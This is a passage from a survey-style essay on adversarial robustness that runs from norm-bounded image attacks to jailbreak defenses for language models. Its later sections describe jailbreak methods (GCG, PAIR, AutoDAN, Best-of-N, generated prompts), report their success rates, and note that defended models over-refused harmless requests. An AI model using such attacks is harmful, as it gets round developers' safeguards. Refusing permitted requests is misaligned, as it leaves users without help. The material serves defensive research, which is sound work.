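| The sign of the sum | Moves the sum by 400, from about 200 to −200 | Nearly harmless, since the sum moves by 2 |

No model can avoid this conflict. Assume for simplicity that x₀ always equals y. Starting from an input of class 1, an ℓ∞ attacker can lower every weak value by 0.04, which leaves x₀ = 1 but makes the weak values typical of class −1. An ℓ1 attacker can produce the same kind of input from class −1 by adding 2 to x₀. Whatever the model answers, one of the two attackers succeeds. Tramèr and Boneh proved that the average error over both attackers is at least 50%, which is the error of a model that always answers "1".

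Copied labels also become unreliable in this example. Each attacker's changes are small in that attacker's own norm, but together they allow the same input to come from either class. Adding another norm to a threat model can therefore make its labels less reliable, just as raising ε can.

Tramèr and Boneh proved a similar, slightly weaker result for ℓ∞ changes combined with rotations and shifts. An attacker who can move the strong value to a different position can hide it among the weak ones. Ignoring every position where the strong value might land prevents this, but leaves the model with only the weak values, which an ℓ∞ attacker can override. This may partly explain why ℓ∞ training made MNIST networks so sensitive to shifts, though real digits are much more complicated than the made-up data.

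The conflict also appeared on CIFAR-10, but it was milder. Tramèr and Boneh used an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255 and an ℓ1 budget of 2,000/255, or about 7.8. A network trained on ℓ∞ changes had 71.0% accuracy against ℓ∞ attacks, but only 16.4% against an attacker who could choose either norm for each image. Training on ℓ1 changes transferred much better, giving 53.4% accuracy against ℓ∞ attacks and 53.1% against the attacker who could choose.

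Training on whichever attack was worse for each image raised accuracy against that attacker to 61.1%. Without a conflict between the two kinds of robustness, a single network could have reached 66.2%, the lower of the two specialized networks' scores. Across the experiments, training networks to resist several kinds of change instead of one usually lowered accuracy by 5 to 10 percentage points. MNIST was the exception, with a larger drop. Networks trained there on ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ attacks together learned the same threshold filters as before, and the better network had only about 52% accuracy against an attacker who could use any of the three.

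Even a model trained on several kinds of change may fail when an attacker mixes them. Tramèr and Boneh's CIFAR-10 network, trained on ℓ∞ changes and rotations, had 65.7% accuracy when the attacker had to pick one kind, and 56.0% when the attacker could combine a smaller rotation with smaller pixel changes. On MNIST, the figures were 83.8% and 62.6%. Mixing ℓ1 and ℓ∞ changes hardly helped the attacker, which fits their proof that mixing these two makes no difference for a linear classifier.

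Later researchers tried to make training on several norms more effective and less computationally demanding. Tramèr and Boneh's method runs every attack on every image, so the computation grows with the number of attacks. *Learning to Generate Noise for Multi-Attack Robustness* (2020) reduces the computation by covering the attacks over the course of training instead of using them all at once. *Adaptive Smoothness-weighted Adversarial Training for Multiple Perturbations with Its Stability Analysis* (2022) treats the difficulty as an optimization problem and reports better results from weighting the attacks. Both methods still require someone to list the attacks in advance.

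### Attacks that the defender has not seen

Real attackers can invent something new, so Gilmer and colleagues suggested holding back some kinds of change during training and using them only for testing. Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, did this on a large scale. They trained 48 networks against eight different attacks, using 100 ImageNet classes. Their test for networks trained on ℓ∞ or ℓ2 changes consisted of six other attacks:

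- Snow, fog and Gabor attacks partly cover the picture with simulated weather or striped noise, choosing the details that most confuse the network.
- An elastic attack bends the image slightly.
- A JPEG attack changes the numbers that an image file stores after compression.
- An ℓ1 attack changes pixels under the remaining norm.

They ran each attack at six strengths and compared the network's accuracy with the best accuracy of networks trained against that same attack. A score of 100 means the network matched that best accuracy. The table shows selected results, with the average over the six unforeseen attacks in the last column.

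| Training | Accuracy on unaltered images | Score against ℓ∞ | Score against unforeseen attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 86.7% | 7.3 | 14.0 |
| ℓ∞, 1/255 | 86.2% | 46.4 | 30.7 |
| ℓ∞, 4/255 | 83.9% | 72.1 | 42.3 |
| ℓ∞, 32/255 | 70.8% | 88.1 | 31.8 |
| ℓ2, 2,400/255 | 76.8% | 79.6 | 50.7 |

These results are the best evidence for the stepping-stone claim. ℓ2 training improved the scores against snow, Gabor noise and elastic bending, even though an ℓ2 ball contains no changes like snow. Fog was the only exception. Training with even the smallest ℓ∞ budget more than doubled the average score and lowered accuracy on ordinary images by only half a percentage point.

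Norm-bounded training improves robustness to unforeseen attacks only up to a point. Raising the ℓ∞ budget from 4/255 to 32/255 improved the ℓ∞ score by 16 points but lowered the unforeseen score by more than 10. A researcher who measured only ℓ∞ robustness would have missed the decline. Kang and colleagues took this as a sign that training had begun to fit ℓ∞ changes too closely. Training on ℓ∞ and ℓ2 together used twice the computation of ℓ2 training and raised the best unforeseen score only from 50.7 to 50.9.

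Kang and colleagues concluded that existing defenses provide little robustness to unforeseen attacks. That seems too harsh, since the average score across six tests rose from 14.0 to 50.7, though networks trained on the attack used in the test scored above 80. The average also makes the transfer look somewhat broader than it is, because one of the tests uses another pixel norm and the JPEG attack uses an ℓ∞ limit on compressed values.

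Methods that never use adversarial examples also helped, without lowering accuracy on ordinary images. AugMix, which trains a network on random mixtures of simple image edits, raised a standard network's score from 13.2 to 23.2. Pretraining a larger network on about a billion images raised its score from 13.4 to 19.0. Both scored far below ℓ2 training, so more data alone wasn't a substitute for it. Kaufmann and colleagues (2023) later expanded the benchmark to nineteen attacks outside the ℓp norms, eighteen of them new.

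Transfer of robustness is easiest to explain when the changes allowed by the new attack overlap with those allowed by the old one. In Scionis and colleagues' comparison, the CIFAR-10 model trained on ℓ∞ changes held up fairly well against ℓ2 attacks but badly against ℓ1 attacks. An ℓ2 change of 0.5 spread evenly over the image moves each value by only about 2.3/255, well within the ℓ∞ limit of 8/255. Only changes concentrated in a few pixels exceed that limit, and an ℓ1 attacker gains the most from concentrating them.

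*Formulating Robustness Against Unforeseen Attacks* (2022) gives a more general condition. It sets an upper limit on how much a model's loss can rise when an attacker can make changes that training didn't cover. The limit depends on how much those changes can alter the features the network computes from an image before choosing a label. A network trained on small perturbations should therefore withstand fog if fog barely changes its features. Training inside the ball may help keep the features stable under fog, but it doesn't guarantee this, because fog moves images outside the ball, where training didn't constrain the features.

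### Robust features and what else they are good for

From about 2018, some researchers offered a different reason to train models on norm-bounded perturbations. Even if the resulting models don't stop attackers, they may learn better representations of images.

In the made-up task, x₀ is a robust feature against an ℓ∞ attacker, because a small change can't reverse what it indicates. The weak values are non-robust features. Together they predict the class very well on ordinary data, but a small change to each can make them indicate the opposite class. Ordinary training rewards a model for using both kinds of feature.

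Ilyas, Santurkar, Mądry and colleagues argued in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019) that image classifiers rely partly on patterns that help predict the class but that people can't see. In one experiment, they altered pictures slightly so that a network would take them for a different class, then labeled each picture with that wrong class. A person would have seen a frog labeled "dog", for instance. A new network trained only on these pictures still classified ordinary, correctly labeled test pictures far better than chance, so the alterations must have contained patterns that help identify real dogs.

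On this view, adversarial training makes a model stop relying on patterns that predict the label but that small changes can reverse. The patterns it still uses should be closer to the ones people use. Tsipras and colleagues had found signs of this when they displayed networks' gradients as images. An ordinary network's gradients look mostly like noise, while a robust network's tend to follow the edges and shapes that people would point to.

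A feature is robust only relative to a set of changes. In the made-up task, x₀ is robust against an ℓ∞ attacker but fragile against an ℓ1 attacker. Training against perturbations in one norm ball selects features that withstand those perturbations, and these may not be the features people use. For example, the threshold filters on MNIST are robust to ℓ∞ changes but have little to do with how people read digits.

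A more practical benefit is in transfer learning, where developers adapt a network trained on one large collection of images to a new task. Salman, Ilyas and colleagues, again including Mądry, reported in *Do Adversarially Robust ImageNet Models Transfer Better?* (2020) that robust networks often did better than ordinary ones after this adaptation, even though they were less accurate on ImageNet itself. If so, a developer might prefer a robust network even for a task where attacks are not a concern.

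### Models of the brain

Neuroscientists use image networks to predict how parts of the brain respond to pictures, and many networks now do this about equally well. In *Targeted Perturbations Reveal Brain-Like Local Coding Axes*, McNeal and Ratan Murty (2025) looked for a test that would distinguish these networks.

They used brain scans of four people who had each seen the same 1,000 pictures three times. The study covered three regions, which respond most strongly to faces, bodies and scenes. For each network, they fitted a linear formula that predicts the brain's response from the network's internal features. They then searched for the small perturbation that changed the predicted response most:

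$$s=\max_{\|\delta\|_p\le\varepsilon}\big|\hat r(x+\delta)-\hat r(x)\big|$$

Here r̂ is the predicted response of one small piece of brain tissue. The researchers compared 14 existing networks with adversarially trained versions of one common design, and ran nearly two million attacks.

All the networks predicted the recorded responses with similar accuracy, but the robust networks' predictions were much more stable under perturbation. At an ℓ2 budget of 5, which a pilot test suggested is too small for people to detect, a perturbation could push an ordinary network's high prediction for a face far outside the expected range.

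Perturbations designed with robust networks were also more meaningful. When McNeal and Ratan Murty allowed larger changes, perturbations designed with a robust network to alter the face region's response made pictures look either more like faces or less like them. Those for the scene region turned people into background or blurred parts of the scene. These perturbations also tended to affect the predictions of other models, especially robust ones, whereas perturbations designed with ordinary networks mostly worked only on the network used to design them.

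The stability result is weaker evidence than it seems. Adversarial training makes a network less sensitive to small perturbations, so it isn't surprising that formulas built on its features are less sensitive too. Nobody has shown that the brain stays stable under these changes. McNeal and Ratan Murty recorded no new responses, and described their images as predictions for later experiments to test. The face-like changes are better evidence, since the network wasn't trained to produce them, and they agree with Gaziv and colleagues' success in changing what people see. Reznik and colleagues' finding that robust classifiers often label pictures differently from people is evidence to the contrary.

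### The cost in ordinary accuracy

Robust models usually make more mistakes on unaltered images. Mądry and colleagues' large CIFAR-10 network correctly classified 95.2% of unaltered test images after standard training and 87.3% after adversarial training. On MNIST, accuracy fell only from 99.2% to 98.8%.

The features argument suggests that robust models lose accuracy because they ignore useful information. Suppose that x₀ in the made-up task equals y only 90% of the time. A model that uses the weak values is right about 97.7% of the time on unaltered inputs, while one that relies on x₀ alone is right 90% of the time, with or without an ℓ∞ attack. More training data can't recover the lost accuracy while the robust model ignores the weak values.

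This doesn't prove that robustness must reduce accuracy on photographs. Mangal and colleagues' argument that accuracy and robustness can coexist requires well-separated classes, but in the made-up task any input could come from either class. People recognize both ordinary and slightly altered photographs well, so a classifier that does the same must be possible for small perturbations.

In practice, the loss of accuracy on unaltered images has shrunk but not disappeared. The CIFAR-10 record holder on RobustBench now scores 93.68% on these images, nearly as high as Mądry and colleagues' network did without any defense. But ordinary models have improved too, and *VanillaBench* found that a gap remains. The loss also depends heavily on the perturbation size allowed in training. In Kang and colleagues' experiments, ℓ∞ training lowered accuracy by 0.5 points at 1/255 and by 15.9 points at 32/255.

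Training with a small perturbation budget may be better for someone who wants the side benefits. It provided much of the gain against unforeseen attacks and barely reduced ordinary accuracy, although the resulting model would score poorly on a leaderboard that tests at 8/255.

### What Goodfellow and Mądry argued later

In 2017, Mądry and colleagues wrote that their results suggested secure neural networks were "within reach", but they already described richer measures of similarity as future work. In the study of rotations, Mądry and his co-authors said that research needed notions of similarity beyond pixel distances, and they proposed combining those distances with rotations and shifts as the next step. The papers on features and transfer learning then argued for robustness on grounds other than security. They presented it as a way to influence what a model learns, which is worth studying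 even if no attacker stays within a norm bound.

Goodfellow co-wrote the 2018 paper, which concluded that solutions to the norm-bounded problem had not generalized and that researchers now needed more realistic ways to evaluate models. He still defended work on small perturbations as basic research. In *A Research Agenda* (2019), he described a weakness that remains even when robust error falls. Most defenses are fixed once training ends, so an attacker who finds one input that fools the model can submit it repeatedly and succeed every time, even if the model fails on only 1% of inputs. Goodfellow recommended studying models that change each time they run, so that an attack that worked once might not work again.

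## Whether the reasons carry over to language models

Much of the research on adversarial attacks has moved from image classifiers to large language models, the programs behind chatbots. These models read and write text as tokens, each a word or a piece of one. A much-studied attack is the jailbreak, a prompt that gets a model to produce something its developer trained it to refuse. If a model also accepts pictures, an attacker can still alter the pixels within a norm ball. But text has no pixels, so text attacks are a good test of how far the four arguments for norm balls depend on images.

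### Counting changes to a text

Replacing "safe" with "unsafe" in the sentence "The medicine is safe for children" changes one word and reverses the meaning. "Kids can take this drug without danger" keeps the meaning but shares no word with the original. The closest thing to an ℓ0 norm for text is the edit distance, the fewest word replacements, insertions and deletions needed to turn one text into another. It is 1 for the reversal and 7 for the paraphrase. A budget of one edit therefore allows the reversal but not the paraphrase, and a budget of seven allows every sentence of up to seven words.

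Changing a photograph's pixels by at most one brightness step rarely changes what it shows. Text has no comparably small edit, since changing even one character can turn "now" into "not". Software stores tokens as numbers, but these are only positions in a vocabulary list, so token 500 is no closer in meaning to token 501 than to token 40,000.

### No original prompt to stay close to

Evaluators of image classifiers can reuse the original image's label, but a jailbreak has no label to copy. Let h(r) equal 1 if a response r is harmful and 0 otherwise. The attacker then wins by finding any prompt x for which

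$$h\big(f(x)\big)=1$$

*Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs* (Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues, 2026) describes the shift to language models as a move from label invariance to output safety. The prompt matters only because it triggers the output, so an attack doesn't have to preserve the prompt's meaning. Someone who wants a prohibited answer from a chatbot can switch languages, invent a story or spread the request over several messages. In Gilmer and colleagues' terms, this attacker has an unconstrained input.

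Researchers can limit such an attacker without measuring a distance. *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks* (2024) proposes a limit on perplexity, a measure of how unlikely a text is, estimated from short runs of tokens in a large collection of writing. The limit applies to the finished prompt, so there is no need to compare it with an original. On models with safety training, attacks adapted to stay within the limit still worked, but less often for the same amount of computation. Because a computer can check whether a prompt is within the limit, researchers can compare attacks as they would with a norm ball, without assuming that any meaning has stayed the same.

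### Norm balls inside the model

Norms become usable again after a language model's first step, when it looks up each token in a table and replaces it with a long list of numbers called an embedding. Embeddings can change by any amount, so a norm can measure the change and gradients can guide the search for the most harmful change.

Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, used this for what they call continuous adversarial training. Each harmful request x in their data comes with a refusal y and a harmful reply ŷ. The attack may move every token's embedding by an ℓ2 distance of at most ε, and it looks for the movement that makes the harmful reply most likely:

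$$\delta^*=\arg\max_{\|\delta_i\|_2\le\varepsilon\ \text{for every token } i}\ \log p_\theta\big(\hat y\mid E(x)+\delta\big)$$

Here E(x) is the list of embeddings and p_θ is the probability the model gives to a reply. Training then adjusts the parameters θ to minimize

$$-\log p_\theta\big(y\mid E(x)+\delta^*\big)+\log p_\theta\big(\hat y\mid E(x)+\delta^*\big)-\log p_\theta(y_u\mid x_u)$$

The first term makes the refusal more likely under attack, and the second makes the harmful reply less likely. The third term uses ordinary requests x_u with helpful answers y_u, because without them a model may learn to refuse everything. This is Mądry and colleagues' min-max scheme, except that the attack targets a particular harmful reply and the "correct label" is always a refusal.

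The main advantage of attacking the embeddings is speed. Each attack takes 20 passes through the model, compared with 2,570 for an earlier method called R2D2, which trained on attacks made of real text.

Xhonneux and colleagues then tested the trained models against attacks that use real text. GCG appends a string of tokens chosen with the help of gradients, AutoDAN evolves prompts with a genetic algorithm, and PAIR uses another language model to rewrite the request repeatedly. The table shows the share of 40 harmful requests on which each attack succeeded, before and after training.

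| Model | GCG | AutoDAN | PAIR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 87.5% → 17.5% | 65% → 0% | 90% → 77.5% |
| Gemma-2B | 70% → 5% | 12.5% → 5% | 27.5% → 15% |
| Llama-2-7B | 42.5% → 5% | 10% → 0% | 0% → 0% |
| Phi-3-mini | 25% → 5% | 12.5% → 2.5% | 40% → 40% |

The protection is large and consistent against GCG but patchy against PAIR. The perturbations seem to cause the gains. When Xhonneux and colleagues ran a variant of the method without the attack, GCG's success rate changed by only 2.5 points, or one request in 40. With the attack included, the same variant cut all three success rates on Phi-3-mini to zero.

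Latent adversarial training applies the perturbation deeper in the network. Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, split a model into an early part f, which turns the input into internal activations, and a later part g, which turns those into an output:

$$\min_\theta\sum_i\ \max_{\|\delta_i\|_p\le\varepsilon}\ L\big(g(f(x_i)+\delta_i),\,y_i\big)$$

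They reasoned that later layers represent concepts more abstractly, so a small push there might trigger a failure that would be very hard to find by searching through inputs. On ImageNet photographs, training with perturbations to a later layer improved the trade-off between ordinary accuracy and robustness to 18 unfamiliar attacks by 68% more than perturbing pixels did. Training on norm-bounded pixel changes left most of the saved models less robust to those attacks than before, which is further evidence against the hope that robustness to changes within the bound carries over to other changes.

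*Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs* (Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues, 2024) tested jailbreaks, which Casper and colleagues had not. Its training method perturbed four layers at once, each with its own ℓ2 limit, and aimed the perturbations at harmful replies. On Llama-3-8B, GCG attacks succeeded 19.7% of the time against the original model, 3.9% after ordinary refusal training, and 0.9% after training that added perturbations to the embeddings and the four layers. For PAIR attacks, the rates were 8.9%, 14.3% and 3.3%.

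### A budget that no user can spend

A chatbot user chooses tokens, and the model looks up their embeddings in a fixed table. Almost every point in the ε-ball around an embedding matches no entry in that table and so corresponds to no text. For their larger models, Xhonneux and colleagues set ε at 5% to 7.5% of the average length of an embedding. Two embeddings of average length that point in unrelated directions are about 1.4 times that length apart, or roughly 19 to 28 times ε. The ball around one token's embedding will therefore usually contain no other token's embedding, and a real edit to the text will usually fall outside it.

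The minimum-requirement argument fails here because someone who types text can make almost none of the changes available to the norm-bounded attacker. Xhonneux and colleagues found that an embedding attack with no size limit broke all of their models, including those trained to resist attacks. We can infer little from this about what a user could achieve with words. People who run an open model on their own computers can feed it any embeddings, but they can also remove its refusals more directly by retraining it.

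Casper and colleagues said that they were not trying to stop an attacker with access to the model's internal activations, and that the perturbation size is hard to interpret or to choose in a principled way. The choice of norm seems to matter little here too. They suspected that a plain norm would suit activations badly because different neurons vary over different ranges, but rescaling it did not clearly change the results.

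The perturbation budget, ε, is better understood as a setting for the strength of training. Xhonneux and colleagues found that larger values of ε made models more robust but less useful. Hu and colleagues set ε to infinity to have fewer settings to tune, so only the number of steps limited the attack. Their training still worked, so it needs the gradient search but not necessarily a bound on the perturbation's size.

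*Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (2026) partly explains why training against impossible inputs helps with possible ones, at least for linear transformers, a simplified kind of language model. It derives a bound on the error under attacks on the original inputs, and the bound falls as the radius used in embedding training grows. Because the result concerns a simplified model, it helps explain the observed gains but does not predict their size.

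Certificates also carry over, but interpreting them raises the same difficulty. *Bounded Reachability & Jailbreak Detection via Contraction-Constrained State Space Models* (Thapliyal, 2026) certifies a small linear classifier that reads comments one token at a time and labels them toxic or safe. An attacker may shift every entry of every embedding by up to δ. Each token multiplies the range of possible internal states by up to a factor a, which depends on the classifier's weights, and then adds a fixed amount b. If a is 0.9 and b is 0.01, the range never exceeds 0.1. If a is 1.1, the range can reach about 1,378 after 100 tokens, which makes the certificate worthless.

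Penalizing factors above 1 during training raised the certified share of examples from 41% to 59%. But the proof covers shifts in embeddings, and Thapliyal notes that relating δ to particular text edits requires a separate calibration. The proof also doesn't cover the paper's more complicated jailbreak detector.

### Retests with ordinary-sounding prompts

Hu and colleagues retested both kinds of training on 100 harmful requests. Besides the usual attacks, they used one that produces more natural prompts. It starts from a harmful reply and uses a text generator to fill in prompts that could plausibly have led to it. The table gives success rates against Llama-3-8B. "Best-of-N" submits many randomly altered copies of a request. The last column counts a request if any attack on it succeeded, including simply repeating the request.

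| Training | GCG | PAIR | Best-of-N | Generated prompts | Any attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 39% | 30% | 99% | 98% | 100% |
| Embedding perturbations | 4% | 13% | 0% | 88% | 88% |
| Latent perturbations | 9% | 15% | 0% | 94% | 94% |
| Embedding perturbations and text attacks | 4% | 3% | 2% | 77% | 77% |
| Generated prompts only | 20% | 13% | 88% | 23% | 88% |
| Generated prompts and embedding perturbations | 8% | 8% | 0% | 32% | 36% |

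The fourth row is *MixAT* (2025), which combines perturbations within an embedding ball with attacks in real text. It did better than either alone, but still failed on most of the generated prompts.

Perturbing a fixed set of requests protects well against attacks that search for a particular model's weak spots, but does little against differently worded requests, just as robustness to small pixel changes did little against rotations. The last row shows Hu and colleagues' own method, which first generates varied prompts and then perturbs their embeddings. Its training prompts come from the same kind of generator as the test on which the other methods did badly, so the 32% probably makes it look better than it is. Comparing it with the row above is fairer, and shows that the perturbations still help a great deal against Best-of-N.

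Training that made the models more robust also made them worse at answering harmless requests. On a test of harmless requests that superficially resemble harmful ones, the original Llama model scored 0.660, while the models with embedding training and with Hu and colleagues' method both scored 0.464. Xhonneux and colleagues had found a similar problem in R2D2, which answered only 42.5% of a set of harmless requests phrased as commands, such as "Tell me a story". Most of the harmful requests in its training data were also commands, and the model had apparently learned to refuse requests phrased that way.

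Recent work has therefore concentrated on the variety of attacks seen in training. In *Target-free Latent Safety Alignment*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) add a perturbation λv to the activations, where v has length 1 and the fixed strength λ sets the norm. They search for several directions v at once, favoring those that change the model's later activations strongly and in different ways. They report that this produces more varied harmful behavior to train against, and more robust models.

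For attacks in real text, length may be a more natural measure of size. According to *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* (2026), Fu and colleagues found in 2025 that training on added strings of a given length also defends against quadratically longer strings. Researchers had hoped for the same kind of transfer from small attacks to large ones with norm balls. However, the result applies to added strings, and a plain request in unfamiliar wording may not contain one.

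### The easy problem and the hard ones

Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, compare the old image problem with the new ones. Their co-authors are Carlini and Tramèr. The paper first appeared as *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate*, and its 2026 conference version has the blunter title *Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress*. Its argument runs as follows:

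1. Robustness to norm-bounded changes was a clearly defined problem with simple models and a simple measure of success.
2. After a decade of work it remains largely unsolved, and many evaluations of defenses are still careless.
3. The corresponding problems for language models are harder to define, harder to solve and harder to evaluate.
4. Another decade of work may therefore produce little real progress.

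The loss of the norm ball matters most clearly in evaluation. With no label to copy from an original input, researchers have to judge every response, usually with another language model. Sheshadri and colleagues estimated by hand that, for some attacks, most of the responses their judge counted as harmful may not have been. Xhonneux and colleagues found that their own classifier had labeled harmful answers as safe. A perfect judge would avoid these errors, but *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks* points out that building one would amount to solving the jailbreak problem. Tramèr and colleagues had reached much the same conclusion about a perfect measure of distance between images.

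Evaluations that use text attacks also lack a useful check. With images, an attack with an unlimited budget should always succeed, so if it fails, the evaluator knows that something is wrong with the test. Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues (2025) noted in *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* that automated text attacks often failed even against undefended models, while people working by hand succeeded. A failed attack on a language model is therefore weak evidence of robustness. The check still works for attacks on embeddings, and Xhonneux and colleagues used their unlimited attack for this purpose.

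Rando and colleagues credit the norm ball with allowing quantitative comparisons, certified defenses and strong tests of other defenses. They also call robustness within it a meaningful necessary condition, though not a sufficient one. It is necessary only against attackers who can reach the whole ball. But they class the problem as one of the field's "toy" problems, and they don't suggest that solving it would have made real systems secure. They also don't propose a norm for prompts. In their view, the ball made sense for images because the right answer depends on the input, but no comparable bound is meaningful for a chatbot because there are answers it should never give, whatever the input.

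The step from the third point to the fourth is the most open to dispute, because a problem that is harder to define may still be easier to defend against. A second program can read a chatbot's answer and block it if it is harmful, whereas an image classifier outputs only a label such as "cat", which doesn't show on its own whether it is wrong. Schwinn and colleagues cite strong results for such filters and call them an opportunity that image research never had. Rando and colleagues reply that harmful knowledge can take many forms, including a series of innocent-looking answers, and that layers of filters make a system harder for outsiders to test. They accept that newer models may resist typical attacks better, but see barely any improvement in the worst case.

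### What Carlini and Tramèr argue now

Both men did much of their early work on norm balls, often showing where defenses or the balls themselves failed. Carlini and colleagues gave three reasons to study robustness in 2019. The 2025 paper gives two, studying real security vulnerabilities and advancing scientific understanding, and asks researchers to state which one a paper serves. It argues that showing a chatbot can cause clear and immediate harm is worthwhile even if nobody can define harm precisely. Research aimed at understanding, however, should use formal, well-defined problems, and the paper gives norm-bounded perturbations as the example to follow.

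Carlini and Tramèr now defend the norm ball because it is precisely defined, without claiming that it describes real attackers. They write that researchers who cannot make progress on carefully defined problems have "little hope" with vaguer ones. While setting out an opposing view, that researchers skipped such exercises for language models because they had finally turned to real security, the paper mentions two possible toy problems: jailbreaks limited to an opening of fixed length, and jailbreaks limited to bounded changes to a sentence.

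Schwinn and colleagues, who include both Xhonneux and Casper, reached a similar position independently. They regard attacks on a model's internals mainly as a tool for developers, since most attackers have no such access. One test they propose uses a model trained to withhold a key unless it receives a particular hidden input. An evaluator can tell immediately, without a judge, whether the model revealed the key, and knows in advance that a successful attack exists. They also state the main objection to their proposal, using the norm ball as their example. Image defenses that did well against ℓp attacks could still fail against a simple change of color, and a language model that withholds its key in every test might still comply with a polite request.
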